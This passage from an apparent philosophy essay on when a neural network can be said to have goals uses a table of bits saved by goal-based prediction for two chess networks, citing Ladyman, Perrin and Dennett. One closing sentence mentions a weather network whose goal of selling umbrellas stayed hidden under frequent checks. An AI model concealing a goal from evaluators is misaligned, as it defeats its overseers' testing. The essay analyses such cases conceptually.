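A verdict can also hold under many choices at once. Ladyman argues that scientists are right to treat something as real when it shows up in several independent ways. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, for example, accepted atoms after Jean Perrin had calculated their number by very different methods and got matching results. This table shows how many bits per move the goal of winning saves for three predictors of the two chess networks:

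| Predictor | Network that picks among the six good moves | Network that picks among all legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Can run the network | 0 | 0 |
| Can work out good moves | 2.3 | 0 |
| Can do neither | 0 | 0 |

The network that picks uniformly at random among all legal moves has zeros in every row. Changing the positions, the baseline or the goal would not change these zeros, because no goal can improve predictions of such a choice. We can therefore say, without specifying an observer, that this network has no goals.

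Two of the three predictors also score zero on the other network, one because it does not need the goal and the other because it cannot use it, so the majority should not decide whether the network has a goal. The third predictor's 2.3 bits show a real difference between the networks, which even someone who can run both has to accept. This avoids the result that Dennett found intolerable, because a cleverer observer can predict the network without mentioning its goal and still agree that it has one.

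It also suggests that when nobody states the parameters, the claim should mean that no goal helps any predictor relevant to the purpose, on any relevant input. Agreement among many tests is weak evidence for this if the tests share a condition that would hide a goal, as frequent checks hid the weather network's goal of selling umbrellas.
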